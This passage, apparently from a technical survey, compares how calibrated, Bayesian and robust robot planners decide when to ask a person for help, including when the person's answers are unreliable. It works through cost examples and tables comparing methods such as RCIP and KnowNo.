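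Jiang and colleagues consider whether the person is likely to help. They trained a network on 134 simulated exploration episodes to estimate the long-run value of asking and of continuing alone, and to predict how much progress the robot would make in each case. They report fewer unnecessary alerts and better results for novices, without worse results for experts, but the policy has no bound on its error rate.

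The right way to score the balance between errors and questions is contentious. *PACT* (2026) divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. On the hallway task, RCIP would score 0.98/1.27 = 0.77 and KnowNo 0.98/1.58 = 0.62, but a robot that never asks would score 0.94, although it fails in 41% of episodes. The measure counts each question as one extra step, no matter how serious a mistake would be.

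### Building unreliable answers into the method

A Bayesian planner can treat an answer as one more observation. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes an early model in which the robot could accept a penalty to learn the full state from a person, and a later extension in which the person's answers are random. For the carrot, suppose people name the right bin 90% of the time and each wrong bin 5% of the time. If the person says "orange", the belief in the orange bin rises from 0.37 to 0.91. If they say "toys", the belief in the toy bin rises only from 0.08 to 0.61.

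If choosing the wrong bin costs 10, putting the carrot with the toys now has an expected cost of 3.9. A second, independent answer would reduce the expected cost by 2.9, to 1.0. If each question costs 2, the robot should therefore ask again, whereas RCIP would act on the first answer. However, someone who misunderstood the question will probably repeat the mistake, and a second answer would then be worth much less than 2.9.

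Unreliable answers also make a first question less worthwhile. In Pathak and Krishna's example, the right repair costs 1, a wrong one 11 and a question 3. Their simulated person gives the right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so it should ask when p is below 0.59. With perfect answers, asking would cost 4 and the threshold would be 0.70. In their tests, one question raised the models' accuracy to between 70% and 81%, making them roughly as reliable as the simulated person.

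The robot needs an estimate of that reliability, but the estimate may not have to be precise. *HARPS* (2021) varied both the true and the assumed accuracy of a simulated person who helped a robot catch a target. A person who was right half the time was no more useful than no person. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect overall, though a pessimistic assumption did slightly better. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models the person's trust in the robot as a hidden state that changes with each request and outcome, so the planner can consider how a question now will affect the person's behaviour later.

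Calibrated methods can include people's wrong answers in the loss. The engineer records what people say when the robot asks, lets the robot act on it, and assigns a loss of 1 to any wrong action. *Learn then Test* bounds the overall failure rate, including failures caused by wrong answers. This requires another source for the true intent, such as a careful check after the episode, because the answer being tested can't also serve as the label.

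This loss no longer falls steadily as the robot becomes more cautious. If 10% of answers are wrong, a robot that always asks and obeys fails 10% of the time, so asking more cannot meet a 5% limit. Even with a 15% limit, that robot would have only about a 72% chance of passing a test that allows 43 failures in 400. The engineer therefore needs several starting points and the stopping rule of *Learn then Test*.

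A robot that plans strictly for the worst case (min-max) would never ask a question if any answer might be wrong. Every bin would still have a worst-case loss of 10 after the person replied, and asking would add 2, for a total of 12. To make questions useful, the engineer has to assume that answers are always right or use probabilities.

### What each position pays for caution

Calibrated systems are cautious by asking questions and keeping wider margins, and they need hours of recorded episodes. Bayesian planners require modelling and computation that can take seconds per decision. Robust planners cause delays and detours because they must leave room for movements that rarely happen.

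No study seems to compare all three positions directly on one task. Some experiments compare a calibrated method with a method related to one of the other two positions.

| Task | Calibrated method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway, simulated | RCIP: 86% success, 27% help | Entropy rule: 61% success, 3% help |
| Drone and frisbee, simulated | Adaptive regions: path found and frisbee avoided in 83% of runs | Model with normally distributed errors: 97% |
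| Arm beside a person, recorded movements | Single cut-off for the body: at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | Worst-case speed limit: at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The closest that Lidard and colleagues come to a Bayesian baseline is the entropy rule, under which the robot asks for help when the predicted actions are too close to equally likely. It is a weak baseline because it ignores the harm of errors and the burden of questions. Even so, in bimanual sorting the entropy rule's set of actions included the right one 94% of the time, with a help rate of 88%, while RCIP's set included it 75% of the time, with a help rate of 85%. The robot also completed 83% of the 30 executed cases under the entropy rule, compared with 67% under RCIP. Part of the difference arises because Lidard and colleagues fixed RCIP's miss rate at 25%, while the entropy rule keeps every action in the set whenever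 the robot asks for help.

They did not test a robust planner or report travel times. In the hallway task, a robot with a robust planner could wait until the other car had entered a hallway and then take a different one. It might succeed nearly every time without asking, and the only drawback would be a delay, which their measures leave out.

An invented example shows how a fair comparison might turn out. Of 100 objects, 60 are clear and 40 are ambiguous. The robot's top guess is right 97% of the time for clear objects and 55% of the time for ambiguous ones. Answers to its questions are right 90% of the time. The penalty is 10 for putting an object in the wrong bin and 2 for asking a question.

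| Policy | Questions | Wrong bins | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 19.8 | 198 |
| Ask about ambiguous objects | 40 | 5.8 | 138 |
| Ask about everything and obey | 100 | 10.0 | 300 |

A robust robot that trusts every answer asks about every object, and it puts more objects in the wrong bin than a robot that asks only about the ambiguous ones. This is because an answer that contradicts the robot's guess about a clear object is more likely to be wrong than right. A Bayesian robot with accurate probabilities asks only about ambiguous objects, and a calibrated robot with a 15% limit can do the same. If the penalty for a question rises to 4, the Bayesian robot stops asking, because its average penalty for an ambiguous object is 4.5 if it guesses and 5 if it asks. It then gets 19.8% of objects wrong, while the calibrated robot has to keep asking to stay within its limit.
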